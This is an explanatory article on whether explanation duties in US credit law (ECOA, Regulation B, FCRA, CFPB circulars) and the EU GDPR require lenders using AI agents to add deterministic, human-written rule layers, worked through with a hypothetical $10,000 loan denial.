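# Do legal duties to explain decisions force AI agents to have deterministic decision layers?

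## Explanation duties and deterministic decision layers: the basics

An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell a person or a court why a decision was made or how the decider reached it. US lenders have this duty when they refuse credit, and public authorities in many countries have it when they deny a permit or benefit. Lenders now hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model and take several steps, such as reading documents and calling other software, to finish a task. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at its output. Some software vendors therefore argue that a deterministic decision layer, or "rule layer", must stand between the agent and the person. This layer is a set of fixed, human-written rules that makes the final decision or can block it. Whether explanation duties require such a layer is disputed.

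### What the duties ask for

US credit law puts the duty to explain a decision on the lender. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts it on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The EU AI Act puts it on the deployer, the body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Administrative law puts it on the public authority, which may have to defend its reasons in court. A lender that rents its language model from another company still has to send the letter explaining its decision itself.

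In a hypothetical case, someone applies for a $10,000 loan. The applicant's card balances are at 82% of the limit, and they have made two late payments in the past year. They have been in their current job for nine months and earn $3,400 a month, with $1,300 (about 38%) going to existing debts. The lender's scoring model turns facts like these into a single number, which for this applicant is 490. The lender requires 620, so it refuses the loan.

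A law could require the lender to explain this decision in any of three ways. The first is to give the reasons for this particular decision, such as card balances too close to the limit and recent late payments. The second is to describe the general logic of the system, meaning which facts the scoring model takes in, roughly how it weighs them and where the cut-off lies. That description is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't tell this one which facts led to the refusal. The third is to justify the decision under a legal standard, by arguing that the law permits it. A true reason can fail as a justification. For example, if a lender refused people for their religion and said so in the letter, its explanation would be accurate but would show that the refusal was illegal.

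The US credit notice must give reasons of the individual kind. According to the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer lending, the notice is meant to prevent discrimination, educate applicants and keep the underlying data accurate. The regulator's official commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the lender can't just write that 490 is less than 620, because the regulation treats "you did not reach the qualifying score" as an insufficient reason, as the American Bar Association notes.

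This already complicates the case for a rule layer. A fixed, human-written rule makes the final decision by comparing 490 with 620. The reason this gives is true but insufficient, because the applicant has a right to the reasons for the 490 itself, and those depend on whatever produced it.

### From the documents to the letter

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) divides a financial AI agent into six parts. The language model does the reasoning. The agent itself uses the model to pursue a goal and makes tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a credit bureau's database. A handoff passes one agent's output to the next. Orchestration determines which agents act, in what order and on what information, and the execution trace records all of this. In Han's example of a loan pipeline, a retrieval agent gathers the applicant's data into a profile, a risk agent uses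 the profile to produce a risk assessment, and a decider agent makes the decision. If the risk agent leaves a source of income out of its summary, the decider never sees it, and any explanation the decider gives is based on incomplete information.

The arrangement of the agents alone can change the outcome. Han gave one small language model 32 constructed financial cases, running it first as a single agent and then as a chain of ten. Each arrangement produced the same verdicts every time it was run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

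A "learned model" here is one whose behaviour comes from data rather than being written by hand. For the $10,000 application, the work is divided roughly as follows.

| Step | In the running example | What could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Fetch pay slips, bank statements and a credit report | A fixed checklist, or a language model that chooses its own tool calls |
| Read | Find the $3,400, the $1,300 and the nine months | Usually a language model |
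| Check | Compare these facts with the lender's policy | Rules, or a language model that reads the policy |
| Score | Produce the 490 | A learned scoring model, a hand-written points table, or a language model |
| Decide | Refuse | A rule, a language model, or a human underwriter |
| Write | Put the reasons in a letter | A template with a stock phrase for each factor, or a language model |

Lenders differ in how far down this table they let an agent go. TD, a Canadian bank, stops before the decision. Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending* describes an agent that sorts mortgage applicants' documents, extracts the key facts, calculates income, checks the figures against selected policy requirements and writes a memo for the underwriters. TD says this takes under three minutes, down from an average of 15 hours. Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15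 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026) reports that the agent also gathers missing documents. Other lenders go further. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that autonomously handle credit scoring, risk assessment and communication with borrowers.

Han grades this authority in four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. The same language model can work at any of them. If it only summarises a file, a human makes the lending decision and can explain it, but if the model refuses the loan, the lender has to substantiate what the model did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) similarly distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The 490 is a prediction, "Refuse" on an underwriter's screen is a recommendation, the refusal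 is a decision, and sending the letter executes it.

A language model is a viable option for making the decision itself. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) presents LEXMA, a language model tuned to decide mortgage applications and write the explanations. Its predictive performance is close to that of XGBoost, a widely used learned model of the kind behind many scoring systems.

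It can be unclear whether a system's rules count as human-written. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model extracts machine-readable rules from a lender's policy documents, and the system then evaluates applications against them. People wrote the policy, but a model wrote the version that the system applies. The prototype found policy exceptions and missing information that human reviewers had overlooked.

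The reading step gets little attention in arguments about explanation, although every later step depends on it. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 188 cases, each a question about a synthetic bank statement and loan form modelled on real ones. The best model reached 80.8% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct lists. Newer models may well do better. When that model got a question wrong on one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong on a second set as when it had got the first one right. Most of its errors therefore came from consistent misunderstandings rather than chance. Suppose such a model mistakes a monthly transfer to a roommate for a loan repayment. The $1,300 is then wrong, and a fixed rule about debt payments will produce the same wrong reason from it every time.

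### Five properties that come apart

The words "deterministic", "explainable" and "auditable" cover at least five separate properties, but people who argue for rule layers tend to use them as if each implied the others.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same input gives the same output every time |
| Rule-based | People wrote the rules by hand |
| Interpretable | A trained person can follow how the inputs produce the output |
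| Reproducible | Someone can run a past decision again from stored records and get the same result |
| Faithful | The stated reason did drive the decision |

A boosted-tree model, such as XGBoost, is deterministic but very hard to read. It adds up the outputs of what may be hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. It gives the same applicant the same score every time, say 490, but nobody can find out why by reading through several hundred trees. So if the law required only determinism, much of the learned scoring that lenders already use would pass, and the argument for human-written rules would need another basis.

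Language models can be deterministic as well, at least in practice. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, contrasts the "if-X then-Y" nature of older algorithms with neural networks that usually give similar but different outputs for the same input. That contrast describes how companies usually run these models more than the models themselves. When Han ran a small model on a local machine with its temperature (the setting that lets chance into the choice of each word) at zero, it gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs. Models hosted by a provider were slightly less consistent. One that did not let the user set the temperature departed from its usual verdict once in 960 runs, when it sent a clear credit approval to further review and gave a defensible reason, a single delinquency. Han offers this as a counterexample, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

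Human-written rules are not always interpretable. A lending policy might have grown over twenty years to 3,000 rules, with nested exceptions. A reviewer with enough time could trace any one application through it, but a loan officer with a letter due within days could not. Conversely, a learned model can be interpretable. A trained person can quickly read a logistic regression on five variables because it has one weight per variable, and the weighted sum sets the score.

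Such a regression also shows that a lender may be unable to reproduce its own decisions even with a deterministic, readable model. Han fitted one to 5,808 credit records, then updated it with more data without changing the code or thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate overall, and each always gave the same result for the same application. But they gave different outcomes for 23 of 1,937 applications not used to fit either version. The old version gave one applicant a risk score of 0.5580, above the refusal threshold of 0.55, and refused the application. The new version gave a score of 0.5488 and referred the case for review. A lender that kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal, and any reasons it drew from that version would explain a different outcome. Keeping the old version avoids this problem.

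Reproducibility can also be useless. In another of Han's experiments, a small language model at temperature zero exactly repeated its decisions and its complete written record for all 32 real credit applications in the sample. It approved all of them, including 12 that the earlier regression had refused.

Faithfulness differs from the other four properties because it depends on the explanation given as well as on the system. If a rule layer refuses the $10,000 applicant because of the two late payments, but a misconfigured letter template gives the reason as "length of employment", the letter is false even though the decision is deterministic, rule-based, interpretable and reproducible. Conversely, a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run may still give a faithful explanation on a particular run, citing the card balances when they were the actual reason for the refusal.

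It is hard to tell that case from one where the model merely wrote something sensible. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Wang is writing about language models that account for human choices, but the distinction also applies here. Expert underwriters and prospective customers preferred LEXMA's explanations to those of an untuned language model on measures including clarity and trust. This is evidence that the explanations read well, but readers' preferences cannot establish whether they are faithful.

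### Two answers

Can a lender meet its explanation duties if a learned model makes the decision, or does the lender need human-written rules in practice?

One answer is that only a rule can guarantee a true reason. Suppose the rule layer refuses anyone whose card balances exceed 80% of the limit. An applicant at 82% is refused, and the letter quotes the rule that caused the refusal. Anyone can read the rule and check that 79% would have passed it. With a learned scoring model, the lender has to infer the reason afterwards with a second method, which may be wrong about this applicant even if it is right about most. Researchers do not even agree on how to check these explanations, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Using a language model to decide is worse, because its account of its own reasons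 is just more output. Even Debevoise, arguing the other side, says that such an account "almost certainly won't be accurate". And if a lender can send any reason that sounds plausible, the notice no longer deters discrimination, since an innocuous reason can cover for an illegal one. Rainbird makes a similar argument, which does not depend on the fact that it sells rule-based decision software. It says that after-the-fact rationalisations of a neural network do not meet regulators' expectations, but that a proof tree, a record of how the rules led to the result, does.

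The opposing view is that the law regulates the explanation but not the mechanism that makes the decision. Debevoise separates "rationale explainability", the main factors behind a decision, from "model explainability", a full account of how every factor combined to produce it. On its reading, US credit law requires only the rationale. The law could hardly require more, because human loan officers could not comply either. An underwriter could not say how much her view of the economy weighed against the applicant's nine months in the job, yet no one has required lenders to replace her with a rulebook. As Shanklin and colleagues read it, the official commentary requires the reasons to be accurate but prescribes no single method for selecting them. Lenders can test that accuracy, as Han did with the refused applicant from the old regression. Changing any one of three factors turned the refusal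 into a referral, as the stated reasons predicted. A rule layer would not correct a language model's misreading of the bank statement.

Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Debevoise uses the example of a résumé-scoring tool that can identify the two factors that weighed most in its decision, but identifying those factors is the hard part, and the example assumes it can be done. Debevoise also does not recommend letting generative AI decide alone. Defenders of rules can guarantee that a rule fired, but not that the facts it was applied to were true.

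For the $10,000 applicant, the dispute is about when the lender can vouch for a reason in the letter, such as "your card balances are too high for your limits". Defenders of rule layers think it can do so only if the decision came from a rule about card balances. Their opponents think it can also do so by rerunning the stored scoring model with the balances at 30% of the limit and checking how the score of 490 changes.

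## Giving reasons for a credit denial in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) governs what the lender must tell the $10,000 applicant. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, according to the preamble to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that amended the Act's main regulation in April 2026. The same amendments to the Act added the duty to give reasons.

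The texts that set out this duty differ in legal force. The Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Regulation B, which the CFPB (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) maintains, adds deadlines and rules on what the notice must contain, and an official commentary interprets the regulation paragraph by paragraph. The CFPB has also published circulars, which explain how it reads the law but impose no legal requirements. Two of them dealt directly with AI and credit denials, and the CFPB withdrew both in 2025.

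### When a lender owes a notice

Under the CFPB's definitions, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit on substantially the terms requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or turns down a request for a higher limit. It must then give the customer an adverse action notice. A lender doesn't take adverse action if it changes the terms for nearly all accounts of a certain class, acts on an account in default, or turns down a request for a type of credit it doesn't offer.

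A lender may also have to send a notice if it offers less money than the applicant requested. If the lender offers $6,000 instead of the $10,000 requested and the applicant accepts, there is no adverse action. If the applicant doesn't accept, the lender must send the notice within 90 days of making the offer.

A lender can owe someone a notice before they have filled in a form. Whatever the customer asked, an inquiry becomes an application once the lender has looked at information about them, decided against lending and told them so. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the commentary that covers notices, gives the example of a lender who tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record, which counts as refusing an application. The commentary's examples involve loan officers and phone calls, but a chat agent that answers customers' questions freely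 could easily write the same sentence. A fixed rule that stops the agent from commenting on anyone's chances could keep the lender from triggering the duty by accident, but it wouldn't help to explain a refusal.

The lender usually has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers, so an agent that gathers documents can misjudge whether an application is complete. A lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks the data to decide and the applicant could supply what is missing. If it had enough data, it has to give the real reasons. If an agent never opens the pay slips that an applicant uploaded and refuses the application as incomplete, the stated reason is false because the lender had received them. This is so even if the agent applies its rule about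 missing documents consistently.

The notice must be in writing and state what the lender did. It must include the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on discrimination and the name of the federal agency responsible. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. If the notice doesn't give reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer, so the lender may be writing out its reasons three months after the refusal. It may have updated its scoring model by then, so it needs to have kept the old version, as Han's two regressions showed.

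The duty is lighter in some cases. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the whole notice orally. A business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

The regulation also covers applications that go to several lenders at once, for example through an online marketplace. A single notice can cover all the refusals, but if it gives reasons, it has to show which ones came from which lender. A lender isn't liable for mistakes by whoever sends the notice if the lender supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This protection doesn't extend to mistakes by a vendor whose model made the decision.

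### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. A lender can't meet this requirement by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed the lender's "internal standards or policies".

Rule-based software can record which rule led to a denial, for example "policy rule 14: refuse". A lender that copied this record into its letter would break the regulation, which bans citing internal policy as the reason. The lender must instead state the fact that rule 14 tests, such as card balances. This is easy when a rule tests one fact and harder when it combines several.

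The reasons can be very short because the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted. For example, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" without requiring the lender to say that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. The lender could write only "card balances" in its letter to the $10,000 applicant. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

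The commentary is much stricter about which factors the lender names. When a lender denies credit based on a credit scoring system, it must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the denial, even if the applicant cannot see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example of such a factor is "age of automobile".

These provisions support Debevoise's reading that the law requires lenders to give the main factors in a denial, but not a full account of the model. Lenders must still identify those factors correctly, which can be hard.

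A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the decision draws on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. It covers anyone who acts on one, including employers, landlords and insurers. If the lender used a credit score from the report, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The statute defines these as all the relevant elements that hurt the person's score, in order of their effect on it (CFPB 2024, footnote to Circular 2023-03). The list is generally limited to four factors, with a fifth allowed if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

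The key factors explain the score, but ECOA requires the principal reasons for the refusal, so the lender can't use one list for both without checking. For example, the lender might buy a bureau score that is low mainly because the applicant has made many recent inquiries, while its own scoring model ignores inquiries and produces the 490 from card balances and late payments. "Number of recent inquiries" is then a key factor in the bureau score but not a reason for the refusal. Under the commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

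The FCRA's duty to disclose key factors applies to a credit score whatever method produced it. Its definition of key factors assumes that a score exists and that someone can rank the elements behind it by their effect. The Act does not require the score to come from human-written rules, such as a hand-written table.

### Scored, judgmental and mixed systems

The commentary has separate provisions for different ways of reaching a decision.

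| What led to the refusal | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| A credit scoring system | Factors the system actually scored, with no principal factor left out |
| A judgmental system | Factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed |
| Scoring and judgment combined | The component the applicant failed, or both if the score was borderline and a judgmental review followed |
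| An automatic-denial factor | That specific factor |

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons, and it accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. Both described methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, so they assume that each factor has its own points, as in a points table. A boosted-tree model does not meet this assumption, because the effect of one factor, such as card balances, may depend on another, such as income.

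The commentary comes closest to describing a rule layer in its provision on automatic denials, for reasons such as a bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender or the applicant being a minor. The CFPB wrote the provision for "some credit decision methods", so it covers lenders that choose to use such rules but doesn't require any lender to adopt them.

A rule of this kind makes the letter easy to write, but it can also make the letter less useful. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose card balances exceed 80% of the limit, and does so before it runs the scoring model. An applicant at 82% gets a letter that gives card balances as the reason. The applicant pays the balances down to 79% and applies again. This time the lender runs the scoring model and refuses because of late payments that were on file all along. Both letters are true, and nothing in the commentary seems to forbid this,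 because the lender only has to give the reasons that led to each refusal. But the first letter left out the late payments, which also stood between the applicant and a loan.

Under the provision on combined systems, the lender's reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, even if both stages considered some of the same facts. Suppose the scoring model gives an applicant 630, which passes, and a language model then reads the bank statements and rejects the application. The lender may not know why the language model rejected it, but it can't instead cite the applicant's weakest factors in the scoring model, which are easy to work out. An explainable component therefore helps the lender write the notice only if that component rejected the application.

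None of these provisions mentions language models, so a lender that uses one has to work out how they classify it. The CFPB defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must also be based on data that compare creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants, built to evaluate creditworthiness, validated by accepted statistical methods, and revalidated over time. Any system that doesn't meet these conditions counts as a judgmental system.

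A general-purpose language model with a prompt and a loan file seems to fail Regulation B's test for a credit scoring system. Its developers trained it on text of all kinds, not on samples of loan applicants, and they didn't build it to assess credit. That makes it by definition a judgmental system, the same category as a human underwriter. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a guide for bank compliance staff, confirms that these are the only two types and that a lender may automate its decisions with a system that fails the test. The provision on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", but this could mean the lender itself rather than a human being, because Regulation B's definition of a person includes corporations.

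A language model could arguably count as a scoring system instead. If a lender tuned one on its own past loans and validated it statistically, the model could meet all four conditions. Even an untuned model might count for the purposes of the notice, because the provision on reasons uses the shorter term "credit scoring system", which requires only a mechanical evaluation. BankersOnline points out that the four conditions serve only to decide whether the system may consider the applicant's age. A model that always turns the same loan file into the same risk rating seems fairly mechanical.

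Classifying a system as judgmental limits how it may use age. A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", and a language model that reads identity documents will have the applicant's date of birth in its input. A lender can still add a language model after its scoring model without changing the scoring model's classification, because another part of the CFPB's commentary allows a scored component to keep its classification when a judgmental review follows.

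The label matters less for the reasons themselves, because the general provisions apply to both categories. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and they must be the principal ones. A language model takes in the whole file, so every fact in it might count as "actually reviewed", but a fact that made no difference to the refusal isn't a principal reason. So the lender has to find out which facts mainly determined the output under either label.

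A lender learns a human underwriter's reasons for a denial by asking, and the commentary has no provision for testing the answer. The lender can also ask a language model, but has much less reason to trust its answer. The agent's execution trace can rule out some reasons. If the agent never opened the bank statement, "irregular deposits" can't have been a reason for the denial. But the trace can't show which of the documents the agent did open affected the decision.

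### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give its reasons for refusing someone credit even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. It said that the same requirement applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and that a lender can't use its failure to understand its own methods as a defence. It therefore concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means that it can't give specific and accurate reasons.

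This comes closer to a ban on opaque models than anything in the regulation, but a lender may still use such a model if it can find the true reasons for a denial. To find them, lenders may rely on post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate after the fact how much each input contributed to a result. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that these methods only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, and that validation "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The footnote is a concession to those who doubt such methods, though the CFPB didn't name a model that would fail or describe a test for deciding whether one does.

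Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders that they can't tick the nearest item when the true reason isn't on the list. They have to change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in.

The circular's examples show how specific the CFPB expected lenders to be. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the letter might have to name the type of shop or the goods. The CFPB had in mind a 2008 precedent, in which the Federal Trade Commission sued the card company CompuCredit, alleging that it had limited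 customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

A lender that uses a language model would find this standard hard to meet. A scoring model's inputs have names, such as "occupation code", and the lender can at least look them up. A language model may read "night-shift security guard" on a pay slip and treat the applicant as a worse risk without any field recording that the job played a part. A denial letter that cites "income" could then be wrong even though it looks normal.

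Industry criticism of the 2022 circular was mainly about procedure. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a note from the financial-policy analysis firm FedFin, described the circular as another of the CFPB's "novel rulings" issued without public notice and comment. The note also pointed out that lenders would be responsible even when a third party supplied the model. The procedural objection has some force against the footnote on validation, which has no counterpart in the regulation, but less against the circular's main conclusion, which rests largely on passages from Regulation B and its commentary.

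The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published in January, reports on examinations of auto lenders with machine-learning scoring models, some of which used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, and had not validated that their method of selecting reasons produced accurate results. The examiners told the lenders to test and validate that method. The lenders revised their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication.

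It isn't clear how common the problem was, because the CFPB keeps the lenders anonymous and uses the plural even where a finding may concern only one. The CFPB faulted the lenders for not showing that the reasons they gave were true, but it didn't report that any applicant had received a false one.

The examiners had a good opportunity to demand simpler models or fixed rules when they found lenders using models with a thousand inputs and unvalidated explanations, while the 2022 circular was still in place. The published remedies include neither. In separate examinations of credit card lenders, the examiners looked for discrimination and found that some scoring models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used the same machine-learning algorithms as the lenders to build alternative models, which showed that less discriminatory ones were possible.

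*CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the CFPB's report the clearest direction yet on how lenders should derive notices from machine-learning models. The post was less favorable about the CFPB's repeated insistence that the law contains no "advanced technology" exception, saying it knew of nobody in the industry who had suggested that there was one.

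### What has changed since

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, the CFPB justified the withdrawal by saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not criticize any particular document and left open reissuing some after a review. NCLC has an interest in preserving the circulars' arguments, but it is hard to dispute its central point that withdrawing a circular doesn't change the Act, the regulation or the official commentary. The CFPB can't withdraw the regulation or the commentary as easily, because it adopted them through notice and comment.

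Much of what the circulars contained is therefore still in force, because it was in those texts to begin with.

| Statement in the circulars | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored | In the official commentary |
| Ticking the closest item on the sample form is not enough | In the commentary on the sample forms |
| A complex model is no excuse | Not in those words, but neither the Act nor the regulation has an exception for technology |
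| Lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanation methods | Only in withdrawn guidance and the 2025 examination report |
| "Insufficient projected income" probably won't do for a profession | Only in withdrawn guidance, as a reading of the word "specific" |

The entry on validation matters most for AI agents. The CFPB no longer has a current circular telling lenders to test their explanations, but a lender is still liable if its reasons are inaccurate, and without a test it has no good way of knowing whether they are. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce federal consumer financial law, and some of these laws allow private suits. NCLC advises consumer lawyers to keep using the circulars' reasoning in court, where a judge can adopt it if it is persuasive.

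The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, but did not change the requirements for adverse action notices. The amending instructions leave § 1002.9 and its commentary as they were, and the agency stated that the rule imposes no new or revised disclosure requirements. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which harshly criticises the rest of the rule, also lists the notices among the parts that remain. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it hit one group harder than others, even if the lender didn't intend this. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes that for-profit lenders design for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have it struck down.

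The rule may still make the notices more important. Applicants could use the effects test to challenge a scoring model with statistics on who was denied credit, but the amended regulation requires them to show that the lender intended to treat people differently. That includes using a neutral-looking factor as a deliberate stand-in for something like race. The stated reasons are some of the only evidence about the decision that an applicant receives without going to court, so a deliberate stand-in is harder to spot if those reasons are wrong.

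A further amendment in May 2026 cut the monitoring data that lenders must collect about small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the reasons for denial from this data. The regulation still covers the notice to the applicant.

*CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, reports that the federal banking agencies have also revised their guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks test and oversee their models, to be more flexible and principles-based. A bank may now have more freedom in how it checks a model, but its duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so the new guidance doesn't relax it.

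State law also applies. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi. Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions as well. A notice that satisfies Regulation B doesn't necessarily satisfy these state laws.

### Does any federal text require a rule?

ECOA, the FCRA, Regulation B and the commentary don't require a human-written rule to make or approve the decision, and they don't require the decision to be deterministic. A language model that might decide differently on a second run could still satisfy them, as long as the letter gives the reasons for the run that produced the denial.

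The law rules out refusing credit with a decision-maker that the lender can't explain, but it lets the lender choose the replacement. The commentary requires the actual reasons for a denial and, for scored decisions, all the principal ones. A lender that can't tell which facts drove its language model's refusals can't write a compliant letter, so it has to use something else to make those decisions. This is the best argument for a rule layer, but a fixed rule is only one option. The lender could also use a points table, a learned scoring model whose reasons it has tested, or a human underwriter who reads the file and decides.

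Adding a rule at the end of the process may not even solve the problem. If a language model rates the $10,000 application as high risk and a fixed rule then refuses every application with that rating, the letter has the same problem as it did with the cut-off of 620. The rule would help with the letter only if it based the refusal on the facts themselves, such as the card balances or the late payments.

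## Explaining an automated decision under the GDPR

The GDPR is much less specific than US credit law, which tells lenders when to send a letter and what to put in it. It covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, so the same few provisions govern a refused loan, a rejected phone contract and a suspended driver's account. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and Article 15 lets people ask how such a decision came about. Neither article explicitly says that the organisation must give its reasons, and lawyers argued for years over whether it must. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, ruled that people have a right to an explanation.

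The restriction long predates today's learned models. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive extended the idea to automated decisions in general. The GDPR included it in Article 22. These laws restrict decisions made without human involvement, so they cover a ten-line program as much as a neural network.

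### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has legal effects. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. (Recitals are the numbered remarks at the start of an EU law, which guide courts in interpreting it but create no duties of their own.) If the $10,000 applicant lived in the EU and no human took part in the refusal, Article 22 would cover it.

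A company can't avoid Article 22 by having a person click "confirm" on whatever the computer produces. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. If an underwriter reads an agent's memo, checks it against the pay slips and sometimes disagrees, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

A rule layer doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. If a fixed rule refuses everyone whose card balances exceed 80% of the limit, and no human looks at the file, the decision is as automated as one made by a language model.

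In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. This applies even though the article's phrase "right not to be subject to" might suggest that people have to object before it protects them. The controller therefore needs an exception, and each exception comes with safeguards.

| Exception | Safeguards |
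|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the person | At least the right to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision |
| The person has explicitly consented | The same |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | That law must lay down suitable safeguards, which the CJEU reads as including the same rights |

A lender would usually rely on the contract exception, though it is debatable whether automation is ever "necessary" for a loan decision that a human could have made. A pending amendment to the GDPR addresses this.

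The conditions are stricter for special categories of data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. An automated decision may use these only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. This could be a problem for an agent that reads bank statements, which may show payments to a clinic, a church or a union. A language model given the whole statement receives those payments as input, whereas a scoring model with twenty named inputs receives them only if someone includes them. The lender can reduce this risk by removing such entries before giving the statement to the model, whether or not a rule makes the final decision.

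### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds on them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information without being asked.

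The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, not in the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3). In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gives people a right to a general description of the system, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that a right to such information is a right to explanation. The applicant for the $10,000 loan would have a right to learn about the card balances and the late payments only under Selbst and Powles's reading.

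State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) side with the broad reading in *The explanation dialogues*, because people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. They also point out that France and Hungary wrote a right to explanation into national law while the dispute was still open.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

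Nobody disputed that Article 22 covers the refusal of credit or that a computer produced the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It was less clear whether a score could count as a decision. The CJEU held that it does if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low.

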